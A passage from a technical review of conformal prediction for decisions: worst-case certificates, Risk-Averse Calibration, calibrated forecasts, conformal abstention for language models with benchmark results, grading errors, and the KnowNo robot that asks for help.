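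Neither rule defers in this example because a biopsy is better than deferral under both diagnoses. If deferral were worth 7.5, the worst-case rule would defer on this set, and the expected-utility rule would defer when the chance of melanoma was between 25% and 50%.

### The guarantee behind the worst-case rule

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, make the case for deciding from sets. They consider a system that chooses an action a(X) for each case X and promises that its utility will be at least ν(X), the *utility certificate*. The promise may fail in at most a share α of cases:

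Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

Here u(a(X), Y) is the utility of the action when the right answer is Y. The worst-case rule meets this condition if the certificate is the worst-case utility over the set. By the coverage guarantee, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1−α, and whenever it does, the actual utility is at least as high as the certificate. For the mole above, the certificate is 7. For a mole whose set contains only "benign", the system sends the patient home with a certificate of 10, but the actual utility is lower than 10 if the mole is a melanoma.

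Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, if α is below 0.5, the worst-case rule is best for a system that knows only the sets and their coverage. "Best" means that the rule has the highest average certificate under the least favourable distribution that fits the coverage guarantee.

Their more surprising theorem is that deciding from a well-chosen set can guarantee as much as deciding with all the probabilities known. The proof starts with the best action and certificate for each case, chosen with full knowledge of the probabilities. The set contains every answer for which that action would deliver at least the certificate. The action does so with probability at least 1−α, so the set contains the true answer with at least that probability, and the worst-case rule applied to the set gives a certificate at least as high as the original. In economics, Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*,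 prove a parallel result for decisions based on confidence sets.

The set in this proof depends on the utilities, and building it in effect requires already having chosen the action. According to Simeone's notes, any set with the right coverage supports a certificate, but only a set optimised for the utilities gives the highest one. If a clinic buys software designed to produce small sets, the worst-case rule gives it valid certificates that may be lower than necessary.

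This agent maximises the *value at risk*, the highest utility that an action reaches with probability at least 1−α. This value doesn't depend on how bad the remaining outcomes are. For the mole with a 2% chance of melanoma, an agent who knew that probability and used α = 0.05 for this patient would choose to send them home, because doing so gives a utility of 10 with probability 98%. The same agent would choose a biopsy only if α were below 0.02. The two rules therefore disagree about this patient only if the guarantee is strict or if the set includes melanoma unnecessarily.

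### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues turn the theorem into a method called Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), which needs a model that gives probabilities, a table of utilities and a calibration set.

1. For a case x and a coverage level t, use the model's probabilities to find the highest utility that some action reaches with probability at least t. Call this utility θ(x, t) and note the action.
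2. Choose a number β that rewards coverage, and assign to each case the level t that maximises θ(x, t) + βt.
3. Put into the case's set every answer for which the chosen action has a utility of at least θ(x, t).
4. Calibrate β. For each candidate answer to the new case, treat it as correct and find the smallest β at which at least a share 1−α of the n+1 sets contain their right answers. The candidate enters the final set if it belongs to the new case's set at that β.
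5. Apply the worst-case rule to the final set and report the worst-case utility as the certificate.

If the cases are exchangeable, the certificate holds with probability at least 1−α, however poor the model is. A better model gives higher certificates.

Consider a mole with a probability p of melanoma, where p is below one half. Sending the patient home guarantees a utility of 10 with coverage 1−p, and a biopsy guarantees 7 with full coverage. A biopsy therefore lowers the guaranteed utility by 3 and raises coverage by p, so RAC chooses it when βp exceeds 3. At β = 100, everyone with a melanoma probability above 3% gets a biopsy, and at β = 200 the cutoff is 1.5%. In this example RAC applies a cutoff to the model's probability, as the expected-utility rule does. The expected-utility cutoff of 27% comes from the utilities, whereas the RAC cutoff also depends on how much coverage the user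 demands.

This can make RAC the less cautious rule. Suppose that 2% of the clinic's moles are melanomas and α is 0.05. Sending every patient home gives a certificate of 10, which holds 98% of the time, more than the required 95%. No certificate can be higher, so with a large calibration set RAC would send everyone home, even patients whose moles were probably malignant. The expected-utility rule would order biopsies for those patients. To protect them with RAC, the clinic would have to set α below 0.02 or require separate coverage for melanoma.

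The guarantee also averages over actions. Suppose the system orders a biopsy for 900 of 1,000 patients and sends 100 home, of whom 50 have melanoma. The biopsies all meet their certificate of 7, so the certificates hold for 95% of patients, although half of those sent home have cancer. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the certificate to hold with probability 1−α among the cases that receive each action, which would allow only five melanomas among the 100. The method calibrates a separate threshold for each action. On two real datasets, its miss rate for each action was well below that of the comparison methods, and its utility was competitive.

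However, the stronger guarantee weakens the theoretical case for sets. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best sets still lead to a policy that satisfies this guarantee, but a better policy may exist that no such set produces. The difficulty is circular because the sets determine which patients go home and must also have the right coverage among those same patients.

### Sets that lose an answer when α is tightened

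Kiyani and colleagues point out that the optimal sets for the worst-case rule can lose an answer when α is lowered, unlike the nested sets that an ordinary nonconformity score gives.

An invented rash shows how this happens. The chance of eczema is 80%, of ringworm 12% and of psoriasis 8%. A steroid cream has a utility of 9 for eczema and psoriasis but 0 for ringworm, which it makes worse. A combined steroid and antifungal cream has a utility of 7 for eczema and ringworm but only 2 for psoriasis. Deferral is always worth 6. These are the best choices for this patient at three levels of coverage:

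| Coverage required | Best action | Certificate | Optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Steroid cream | 9 | eczema, psoriasis |
| 90% | Combined cream | 7 | eczema, ringworm |
| 95% | Defer | 6 | all three |

Psoriasis leaves the set when the requirement rises from 85% to 90%, then returns at 95%. The set lists the diagnoses for which the chosen action is good enough, so it can change completely when the action changes. A single score with a movable threshold cannot produce this sequence, and Kiyani and colleagues argue that methods based on such a score can therefore fall short of the best certificate. However, the set would confuse a doctor who used it as a shortlist, because the omission of psoriasis at 90% depends as much on the creams as on the rash.

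### Tests on X-rays and films

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a collection of chest X-rays in four categories. They trained an image classifier on 70% of the X-rays, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They drew up this table of utilities with help from AI:

| Action | If normal | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
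| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| More testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

One comparison method recalibrated the model's probabilities and took the action with the highest expected utility. The other comparison methods applied the worst-case rule to conformal sets built with three existing scores. RAC gave higher certificates and higher average utility than these set-based methods. The expected-utility rule had the highest average utility, but it chose "no action" for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. At α = 0.02, RAC made that mistake for fewer than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower than the expected-utility rule's.

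With these utilities, the worst-case rule selects further testing for every set that contains two or more conditions. It therefore matches the singleton rule with testing in place of deferral, except that a set containing only "lung opacity" also leads to testing.

The table also explains much of the expected-utility rule's poor record on COVID-19. In the table, a missed case scores 8 points lower than testing, and an unnecessary test scores 6 points lower than no action. So if a patient's X-ray is either normal or shows COVID-19, "no action" has a higher average utility than testing until the chance of COVID-19 reaches 43%. A hospital that considers a missed case far worse than an unnecessary test could change the table, and the expected-utility rule would then lead to more tests. The experiment shows that RAC prevents the mistakes it was designed to prevent, with a modest loss in average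 utility, but it doesn't show that the expected-utility rule caused all of those mistakes.

The second test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film has a utility equal to its rating minus 3, and not recommending it has a utility of zero. The worst-case rule recommends a film whose set is {4, 5}, so it again acts on a set of two. At α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 than the expected-utility rule did, but its average utility was 15% lower. In the published version of *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani and colleagues suggest plotting such trade-offs over a range of α to choose a level.

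### The case for calibrated probabilities

Hullman and colleagues object that a set doesn't indicate how likely each of its members is. A mole with a 4% chance of melanoma and one with a 40% chance can both produce {benign, melanoma}, and the worst-case rule gives the same decision for both. Under the expected-utility rule, with the utilities in the table, the first patient goes home and the second gets a biopsy.

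They argue that calibrated probabilities are enough for anyone who wants to minimise expected loss. A forecast is *calibrated* if 4% of the moles it gives a 4% chance of melanoma are melanomas, and the same holds for every other probability. Acting as if the forecast were correct then gives the highest expected utility of any policy based on the forecast alone. This is true for any utilities, so a hospital, an insurer and a patient who value the outcomes differently can all use the same forecast. RAC builds its sets for one table of utilities, and Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether a single method could serve many risk-averse users.

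Hullman and colleagues also point out that experts have information the model lacks. Suppose the doctor learns that the mole with a 2% chance of melanoma has been growing. If growth is 20 times as common in melanomas as in benign moles, whatever the photograph looks like, the odds of melanoma rise from 2:98 to 40:98. That is a 29% chance, just above the 27% at which a biopsy becomes the better choice. The doctor can't do this calculation from the set {benign, melanoma} alone. The example assumes that the doctor combines the two sources correctly, which only experiments with people can check.

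Calibration also has weaknesses. Simeone gives the example of a forecast that ignores the details of each case and always gives the overall frequency. If 2% of moles are melanomas, a program that assigns every mole a 2% probability of melanoma is perfectly calibrated, but a clinic that acts on it sends every patient home, including those with melanoma.

Full calibration is also very hard to achieve when there are many possible answers. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that the amount of data needed to calibrate an existing forecast without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. But they also show that a decision-maker can manage with a weaker condition, *decision calibration*, which requires the forecasts to be right on average among the cases that lead to the same action. In the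 mole example, the average forecast among patients sent home must match the share of them who have melanoma, and likewise for patients who get a biopsy.

If a decision-maker knows only that a forecast is decision-calibrated, acting as if it were correct provably gives the highest worst-case expected utility. With weaker forms of calibration, the best rule is to shift the forecast in an unfavourable direction and act on the result. In tests on two datasets with numerical outcomes, a rule of this kind did better than trusting the forecast when the data changed in a way that kept the weaker calibration intact, and only slightly worse when the data didn't change.

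The result strengthens the case for probabilities, but practitioners still have to establish decision calibration from data, whereas exchangeability alone is enough for conformal coverage. Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be appropriate in medicine.

### Minimising expected loss from a set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, take a position between the two. Their decision-maker wants a low expected loss but knows only the set and its coverage. The least favourable possibility is then that the worst answer inside the set has probability 1−α and the worst answer outside it has probability α. For each action, the expected loss is at most

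worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The best action is the one for which this total is lowest. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the worst-case rule.

The difference matters most for singletons. If loss is 10 minus utility, sending a patient home has a loss of 0 for a benign mole and 10 for a melanoma, while a biopsy has a loss of 3 for a benign mole and 2 for a melanoma. With the set {benign} and α = 0.05, the totals are 0.5 for sending the patient home and 3 for the biopsy, so the patient goes home. If the loss for a missed melanoma is 100 instead of 10, the first total rises to 5 and the biopsy becomes the better choice, even though the set contains only "benign". The worst-case rule would still send the patient home, however large that loss.

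The clinic can also use the formula to check α against the loss from the worst mistake. If that loss is 100, α must be below 0.03 for any singleton to justify sending a patient home. But the set {benign, melanoma} contains every possible answer, so the rule orders a biopsy, as the worst-case rule does, and still doesn't use the 2% probability.

Wang and Dobriban derive the rule for sets that have the required coverage on every input, which no useful method can guarantee without further assumptions. In practice they apply it to sets that have this coverage only on average, so they rely on experiments to show that it works. They also design sets to suit the rule and call the whole method Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP).

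They repeated the X-ray experiment with 20 random splits of the data. With the original utilities converted to losses, ROCP made fewer critical mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. The expected-utility rule again had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes. When they then multiplied the losses for most of the serious mistakes by ten, RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger values of α, while ROCP's stayed stable and nearly matched that of the expected-utility rule. ROCP also made almost no critical mistakes.

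Wang and Dobriban's second experiment, which they describe as a toy, used street scenes from a driving dataset, with an object detector supplying the probabilities of hazards ahead, to the left and to the right. ROCP matched or beat every other method on average loss, including the expected-utility rule, which acts on the model's probabilities and should have an advantage on that measure.

### What the choice turns on

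Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 2% chance of melanoma. Sending them all home misses 20 melanomas, while ordering biopsies for all of them means 980 unnecessary procedures. With the utilities in the table, sending them home totals 9,800 and ordering biopsies totals 7,020, so the expected-utility rule favors sending them home despite the 20 missed cancers. If the clinic finds this intolerable, the utility of 0 for a missed melanoma is probably too high. If it is below −139, the expected-utility rule favors biopsies too.

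If a clinic can say how bad each outcome is and wants the best average result over many patients, it doesn't need the worst-case rule to be cautious. The certificate is more useful to a clinic that has to keep bad outcomes below a fixed frequency, or that can rank outcomes but can't agree on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. The worst-case rule itself needs only the ranking, although RAC uses numerical values for the outcomes to build its sets.

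The choice also depends on whether the model's probabilities are reliable near the cutoff. A utility of −139 for a missed melanoma puts the cutoff at 2%, so a patient with a forecast of 3% gets a biopsy and one with a forecast of 1% does not. Checking such forecasts takes a lot of data. Even after observing 1,000 patients with a forecast of 2%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. Conformal sets don't need accurate probabilities, but a separate guarantee for melanoma also requires many labelled melanomas.

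The choice between a set and a probability also depends on who makes the decision. Software that acts alone has no further information to combine with a probability, so the set's coverage guarantee may be enough. A doctor who receives a deferred case can examine the patient and ask about the mole's history. A probability for each diagnosis in the set gives the doctor a starting point for weighing the findings.

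## Benchmark tests on language models that may decline to answer

The methods described so far score every answer on a fixed list, but a language model that writes free text has no such list. Suppose the skin clinic adds a chatbot, and a patient asks how long to use a steroid cream. If the right answer is two weeks, then "two weeks", "14 days" and "stop after a fortnight" are all correct, as are many longer sentences. The model divides its probability among these wordings, so each can have a low probability even when the model is nearly certain to say two weeks in some form. Each extra word also lowers an answer's probability, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words.

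*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways researchers have tried to keep using prediction sets. Some limit the possible answers, either by asking only multiple-choice questions or, in some robot planners, by having a language model first write a short list of options. Others sample several answers and build the set from those, but the set can't contain a right answer that the model never sampled. If the samples include a right answer for only 80% of the calibration questions, no threshold can give 95% coverage. A third group loosens the definition of "right", for instance by accepting any statement that follows from the reference answer, though such a statement can still be incomplete or misleading.

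Alternatively, the model can write one answer, with calibration applied only to the decision whether to show it. This requires a confidence score for each answer and a threshold below which the system outputs "I don't know".

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, developed this approach and tested it on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. For each question, the system takes these steps:

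1. The model writes its answer, always choosing the most likely next word.
2. It writes ten more answers with some randomness in the choice of words.
3. A further prompt asks the model how many of the ten mean the same as the first, given the question.
4. If the number is below a threshold λ, the system abstains. Otherwise it shows the first answer.

The assumption is that a model's answer tends to stay the same when it is reliable and to vary when it is a guess. This assumption fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

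Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues counted the matches in two ways. The *match count* comes from comparing the first answer with each of the others in turn, and is a whole number from 0 to 10. The *expected match count* comes from a single prompt and averages the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so it can be a fraction such as 7.3.

They set λ by *conformal risk control*, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. Here the loss is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The rule picks the lowest λ for which

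(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where w is the number of the n calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at that λ. With 199 calibration questions and α = 0.05, w + 1 can be at most 10, so the system may answer at most 9 of them wrongly. If it would answer 14 wrongly at a threshold of 6, 11 at 7 and 8 at 8, the rule picks 8.

The "+1" treats the new question as if the system would get it wrong. If the right answer to the new question were also known, the threshold could be set to the lowest value at which the system answers at most 10 of all 200 questions wrongly. If the questions are exchangeable, the new one is as likely as any other to be among the errors, so the chance of answering it wrongly is at most 10/200, or 5%. The actual threshold allows at most 9 errors on the calibration questions, so the total is at most 10 even if the new answer is wrong. The actual threshold is therefore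 at least as high as the one set with every answer known. Raising the threshold can turn answers into abstentions but cannot add wrong answers, so the 5% limit holds for the actual threshold too.

As with prediction sets, α = 0.05 requires at least 19 calibration questions, so the system abstained on everything in the tests with 10 and 15 calibration questions. A simpler rule without the "+1" gave answers with 10 calibration questions, but its error rate with the expected match count averaged 7.9% on one dataset.

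### Results on puzzles and trivia

The tests used two datasets. Temporal Sequences contains puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them that day. The model often answered these with a paragraph of reasoning. TriviaQA contains factual questions with short answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared the two match counts with the log-probability of the answer, a common confidence score. The results below used 3,200 calibration questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. Each cell of this table gives the abstention rate, the joint error rate and the acted-on error rate.

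| Dataset and α | Match count | Expected match count | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 0.05 | 40.5%; 1.5%; 2.5% | 33.1%; 3.5%; 5.2% | 61.4%; 3.8%; 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 0.10 | 11.2%; 6.5%; 7.3% | 11.7%; 8.2%; 9.3% | 21.9%; 8.4%; 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, 0.10 | 100%; 0%; none answered | 65.3%; 7.1%; 20% | 54.4%; 6.2%; 14% |

Every joint error rate was below α, as the theory predicts. On the puzzles, log-probability led to far more abstentions at about the same joint error rate, which fits the problem with long answers.

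With the match count, Gemini Pro abstained on every TriviaQA question. The likely reason is that the count takes only whole numbers, so the strictest threshold that still allows any answers is ten matches out of ten. Gemini Pro probably repeated its mistakes so consistently that it would still have answered more than 10% of the questions wrongly at that threshold.

The TriviaQA results also show how little a limit on the joint error rate can mean. At α = 0.20, the system with the expected match count abstained on 11.5% of the questions and got 16% of its answers wrong. At α = 0.10, it abstained on 65.3% and got about 20% wrong, roughly the same as if it had answered everything. It met the stricter target by saying less, with no sign that its remaining answers were more reliable. (The test set had 200 questions, of which it answered about 70, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12%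 to 31%.)

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that withholding answers at random also lowers the joint error rate. One model in their example answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, for a joint error rate of 0.05%. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, for a joint error rate of 8%, but it might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

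Conformal risk control also limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried rules designed to hold for 95% of calibration sets, and with large sets most of these gave similar results. But their results for small sets can't be right. After 10 calibration questions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so a correct rule with α = 0.10 would have to abstain on everything, yet one of the reported rules abstained on only 0.4% of the puzzles.

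### Two thresholds for multiple-choice questions

Later work mostly tried to control errors among the cases the system accepts. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) does this for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so its method suits language models only on multiple-choice questions. The system accepts a question if the model's confidence passes a first threshold. It then uses a second threshold, computed only from accepted calibration questions, to choose which options go into the prediction set.

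The user chooses a minimum share of questions to accept and a maximum average loss among them. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the right option, and 199 calibration questions pass the first threshold, then at α = 0.05 the sets may miss on at most 9 of those 199. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the 5% limit now applies to the accepted questions alone. (The published formula rounds α(m+1) up, where m is the number of accepted calibration questions, but the guarantee requires rounding down. With 20 accepted questions, rounding up would permit one miss, and the error rate could then reach 2/21, or 9.5%.)

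One version of the method recomputes the first threshold for every new question, using the confidence scores of all n+1 questions, to keep the accepted questions exchangeable. Another version needs less computation because it computes both thresholds only once, and its guarantee holds with high probability. The two versions performed almost identically on two benchmark datasets, though the second was slightly more cautious.

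An accepted question can still get a prediction set with several options. If a system acts only on sets with one option, its error rate on those questions can exceed α, as in the earlier mole example.

### Confidence from inside the model

Xu, Chen and colleagues argue that a system should give a single answer and limit the error rate among the questions it answers, because users can see whether it has answered and then want to know how likely the answer is to be right. In their method, the user chooses what share of questions the system should answer. The method then uses the calibration set to calculate the threshold for answering and a lower bound on how often the answers will be right.

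Suppose there are 999 calibration questions, the model gets 600 right, and the user wants to answer half of all questions. The threshold is the 500th lowest uncertainty score. If 420 of the 600 right answers score at or below it, the bound is

(420/601) / (0.5 + 0.001) × (600/999) = 83.8%,

which is barely below the 84% of calibration answers that were right. The first factor is the share of right answers that the system keeps, the second the share of questions it answers, and the third the model's accuracy. The derivation treats 600/999 as the exact probability that the model is right, although it is an estimate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The result is therefore better read as an estimate than as a guarantee, especially with a small calibration set.

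The paper also proposes a new confidence score. A language model updates a vector of numbers at each layer, and the score is based on the changes made by the *MLP blocks*, the parts thought to hold most of the model's factual knowledge. The score uses the size of each block's contribution, how far the block turns the vector, and whether the vector points in a direction typical of questions the model gets right. A separate classifier learns to combine these signals.

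Xu, Chen and colleagues tested the score on three small models and six datasets of factual, commonsense and mathematical questions. On average, 75.0% of the answers the system gave were right, a higher share than with any other score they tried. An error rate of 25% is still far too high for a clinic.

The gains varied a lot between datasets. With Gemma-3-4B, the new score had a 0.86 chance of giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 0.70 for the best existing score. On CommonsenseQA, the chances were 0.72 for the new score and 0.71 for the best existing one. The new score also needs a lot of labelled data. Building it used 80% of each dataset, leaving 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

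### A limit on the acted-on error rate

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method that lets the user directly set a target for the error rate among the questions the system answers. For each possible threshold, the method counts how many calibration questions the system would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong. It then computes an upper confidence limit for the error rate and picks the threshold at which the system answers the most questions while this limit stays within the target.

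Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% sure that at most 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. If the chatbot answers 300 calibration questions at some threshold, the threshold meets this requirement only if at most 8 of the answers (2.7%) are wrong. With no errors, 59 answers are enough. These figures use the *Clopper–Pearson* limit, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. The simpler Hoeffding limit would require at least 600 answers without an error.

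The tests used seven open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and measured uncertainty by *semantic entropy*, which is calculated by grouping ten sampled answers by meaning. It is zero when all ten mean the same thing and highest when each has a different meaning. Dong and Shinnou calibrated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, using 100 random splits. The table shows results with the Clopper–Pearson limit, and its last two columns give the abstention rate and the acted-on error rate.

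| Model and dataset | Error rate without abstention | Target 5% | Target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 8.8% | 38%; 4.0% | 0.1%; 8.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 28%; 4.2% | 6%; 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 76%; 3.8% | 48%; 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 34%; 4.4% | 14%; 9.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 61%; 4.1% | 39%; 9.0% |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 96%; 5.5% | 87%; 7.1% |

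Better models generally had to abstain less, but abstention also depended on the quality of the uncertainty score. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B made fewer errors than LLaMA-3.1-8B but abstained more at the 5% target, so semantic entropy must have been worse at identifying Qwen's errors than LLaMA's.

For Vicuna-13B at the 5% target, the average error rate exceeded 5%. That average covers only the 14 of 100 splits in which the method found an acceptable threshold. In those splits, the calibration half was probably unusually easy, which made the test half harder. This is consistent with the guarantee, under which a split without a threshold counts as a success. The guarantee would not hold for a clinic that kept drawing new calibration sets until one yielded a threshold.

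The experiments also depart from the theorem. Because one of many thresholds can look safe by luck, the theorem divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, this lowers the number of wrong answers allowed in the clinic's example from 8 to 5 out of 300. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every calibration score as a threshold but didn't divide. They justify this by *fixed-sequence testing*, which tests thresholds in a fixed order without a correction but must stop at the first failure. Their published procedure continues after failures and keeps the last threshold that passes, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The average error rates were still below target in almost every test.

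### Models that choose to abstain

A developer can also train a language model to say "I don't know" by itself. Zhang and colleagues compared this training with an external threshold, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. A trained model has a fixed abstention rate, so they adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions and then compared acted-on error rates.

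The tests covered three training methods. R-Tuning teaches the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The last two columns of the table use a threshold on the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. All figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

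| Training method | Abstention rate | Acted-on error rate | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on a model trained only for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 57% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 44% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 59% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL did better than a threshold on the original model, but mainly because its training also made the model answer more questions correctly. Of the answers that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model for accuracy alone and then added a threshold, it did slightly better than TruthRL on average, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL. Most of the advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 percentage points.

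The threshold's clearer advantage is control over how often the model answers. Under TruthRL's rewards, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 should move this cutoff to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 should move it to 25%, just as changing the penalties does in Chow's rule. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of these rewards, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine settings. With a threshold, one model can be used both in a clinic, where few errors are acceptable, and in a quiz app, where many are.

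Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds to match an answer rate, so the thresholds carry no guarantee on errors. A user could apply Dong and Shinnou's procedure to the same probe scores, as long as the calibration questions were not used to train the probe. Training for accuracy sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less informative, so the probe and the threshold need refitting after any such training.

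Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, compared prediction sets with a model's own abstentions on questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question came in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key details removed, and one with both changes. They built prediction sets at α = 0.10 and recorded the sets' sizes and how often the model itself abstained.

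Set size tended to increase with the abstention rate and decrease as accuracy rose, so it carries some of the same information as whether the model abstains. But accurate models often answered even when they were uncertain, and larger models or step-by-step reasoning did little to change this. This is a reason to use set size as a separate check instead of relying on the model to abstain.

Adding the option to abstain usually enlarged the prediction sets more than removing key details did. Machcha and colleagues interpret this as greater uncertainty, but that is hard to separate from the simpler effect of adding an option, which can itself enter the set and takes probability away from the others. The weak effect of missing details is more worrying in a clinic, where patients often leave out something important. Some models, including GPT-4.1, didn't follow the general pattern.

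Machcha and colleagues couldn't build prediction sets for OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI doesn't release those models' word probabilities. Scores based on agreement between sampled answers don't need these probabilities.

### Errors in judging the answers

All of these guarantees depend on knowing which calibration answers are right. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. For free text, researchers use a program or another language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. The guarantee then limits the share of answers that this automatic judge marks wrong, which may differ from the share that are actually wrong.

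Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their methods for judging answers by hand on 100 answers from each dataset. On TriviaQA, counting how many words of the reference answer appeared in the model's answer produced no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences, the same method produced 13 mistakes, and a standard measure of word overlap produced 45. They therefore asked Gemini Pro to rate the similarity of the model's answer to the reference, which reduced the mistakes to 4.

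They also calculated how much the judge's mistakes weaken the guarantee. The judge marks every wrong answer either wrong or right, so the true error rate is at most the measured rate plus the rate of wrong answers that it marks right. Applying conformal risk control to the judge gives an upper limit of (4 + 1)/101, or about 5%, for the second rate. At α = 0.05, the two limits add up to about 10%, twice the joint error rate the user asked for. In the test with the expected match count, the measured joint error rate was 3.5%, so the true rate could have been as high as 8.5%. Since the system answered 66.9% of the puzzles, up to 12.7% of its answers could have been wrong, instead of the 5.2% in the table.

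On the puzzles, Gemini Pro wrote the answers, counted the matching samples and judged the results, so its mistakes in these roles may coincide. For example, if it misses a conflict between two times, it can overcount the matching samples and also mark a wrong answer correct.

Dong and Shinnou accepted a TriviaQA answer if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 12.5% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on TriviaQA with a different language model as the judge. When it answered only the 72.7% of questions with the lowest semantic entropy, 22.1% of its answers were wrong. Those errors amount to 16% of all questions, not counting any among the answers it withheld. The two studies used different prompts and question samples, so the judges may not account for the whole gap. But a 10% error target could require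 many more abstentions with the language model judge than with the similarity threshold.

Some grading procedures bias the measured error rate in one direction. Xu, Chen and colleagues used a program to mark answers right or wrong, then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 recheck those marked wrong and changed the mark if both models disagreed with it. They didn't recheck answers marked right, so the recheck could only lower the measured error rate. If a judge marks a third of wrong answers as right and never marks a right answer wrong, a certified error limit of 5% allows a true error rate of up to 7.5%.

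Zhang and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, so that a model couldn't score well by exploiting the training judge's weaknesses. However, they left out every question on which any compared method produced an unusable output, such as endless repetition, so their results don't cover some questions that a system in use has to deal with.

A clinic can avoid the automatic judge by having a doctor mark the calibration answers. Marking a few hundred is affordable, and they can be answers to questions from the clinic's own patients. Benchmark questions are a poor substitute, because researchers split them at random into calibration and test sets, which makes the two sets exchangeable by design. Most benchmark questions also have one agreed answer, whereas a patient's question may be ambiguous or impossible to answer without an examination. When a model abstains on a benchmark,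 nobody takes over the question, so these tests can't show whether a person would have done better.

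## Trials with robots that ask a person for help

A robot that follows spoken instructions can usually ask the speaker a question. Trials with such robots can therefore show how often the robot asks and whether it finishes the job after getting an answer.

### KnowNo and the two bowls

The clearest early case is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo works in four steps:

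1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the order.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which of the five options is right, and the software records the probability of each letter.
3. A probability cutoff from split conformal prediction decides which options enter the prediction set.
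4. The robot carries out a singleton and otherwise asks the person to choose from the set.

The model gave a probability of 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and 0.41 to putting the metal one in. Two options that involved rubbish bins got 0.08 and 0.03. The cutoff was 0.21, so the set contained both microwave options and the robot asked, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

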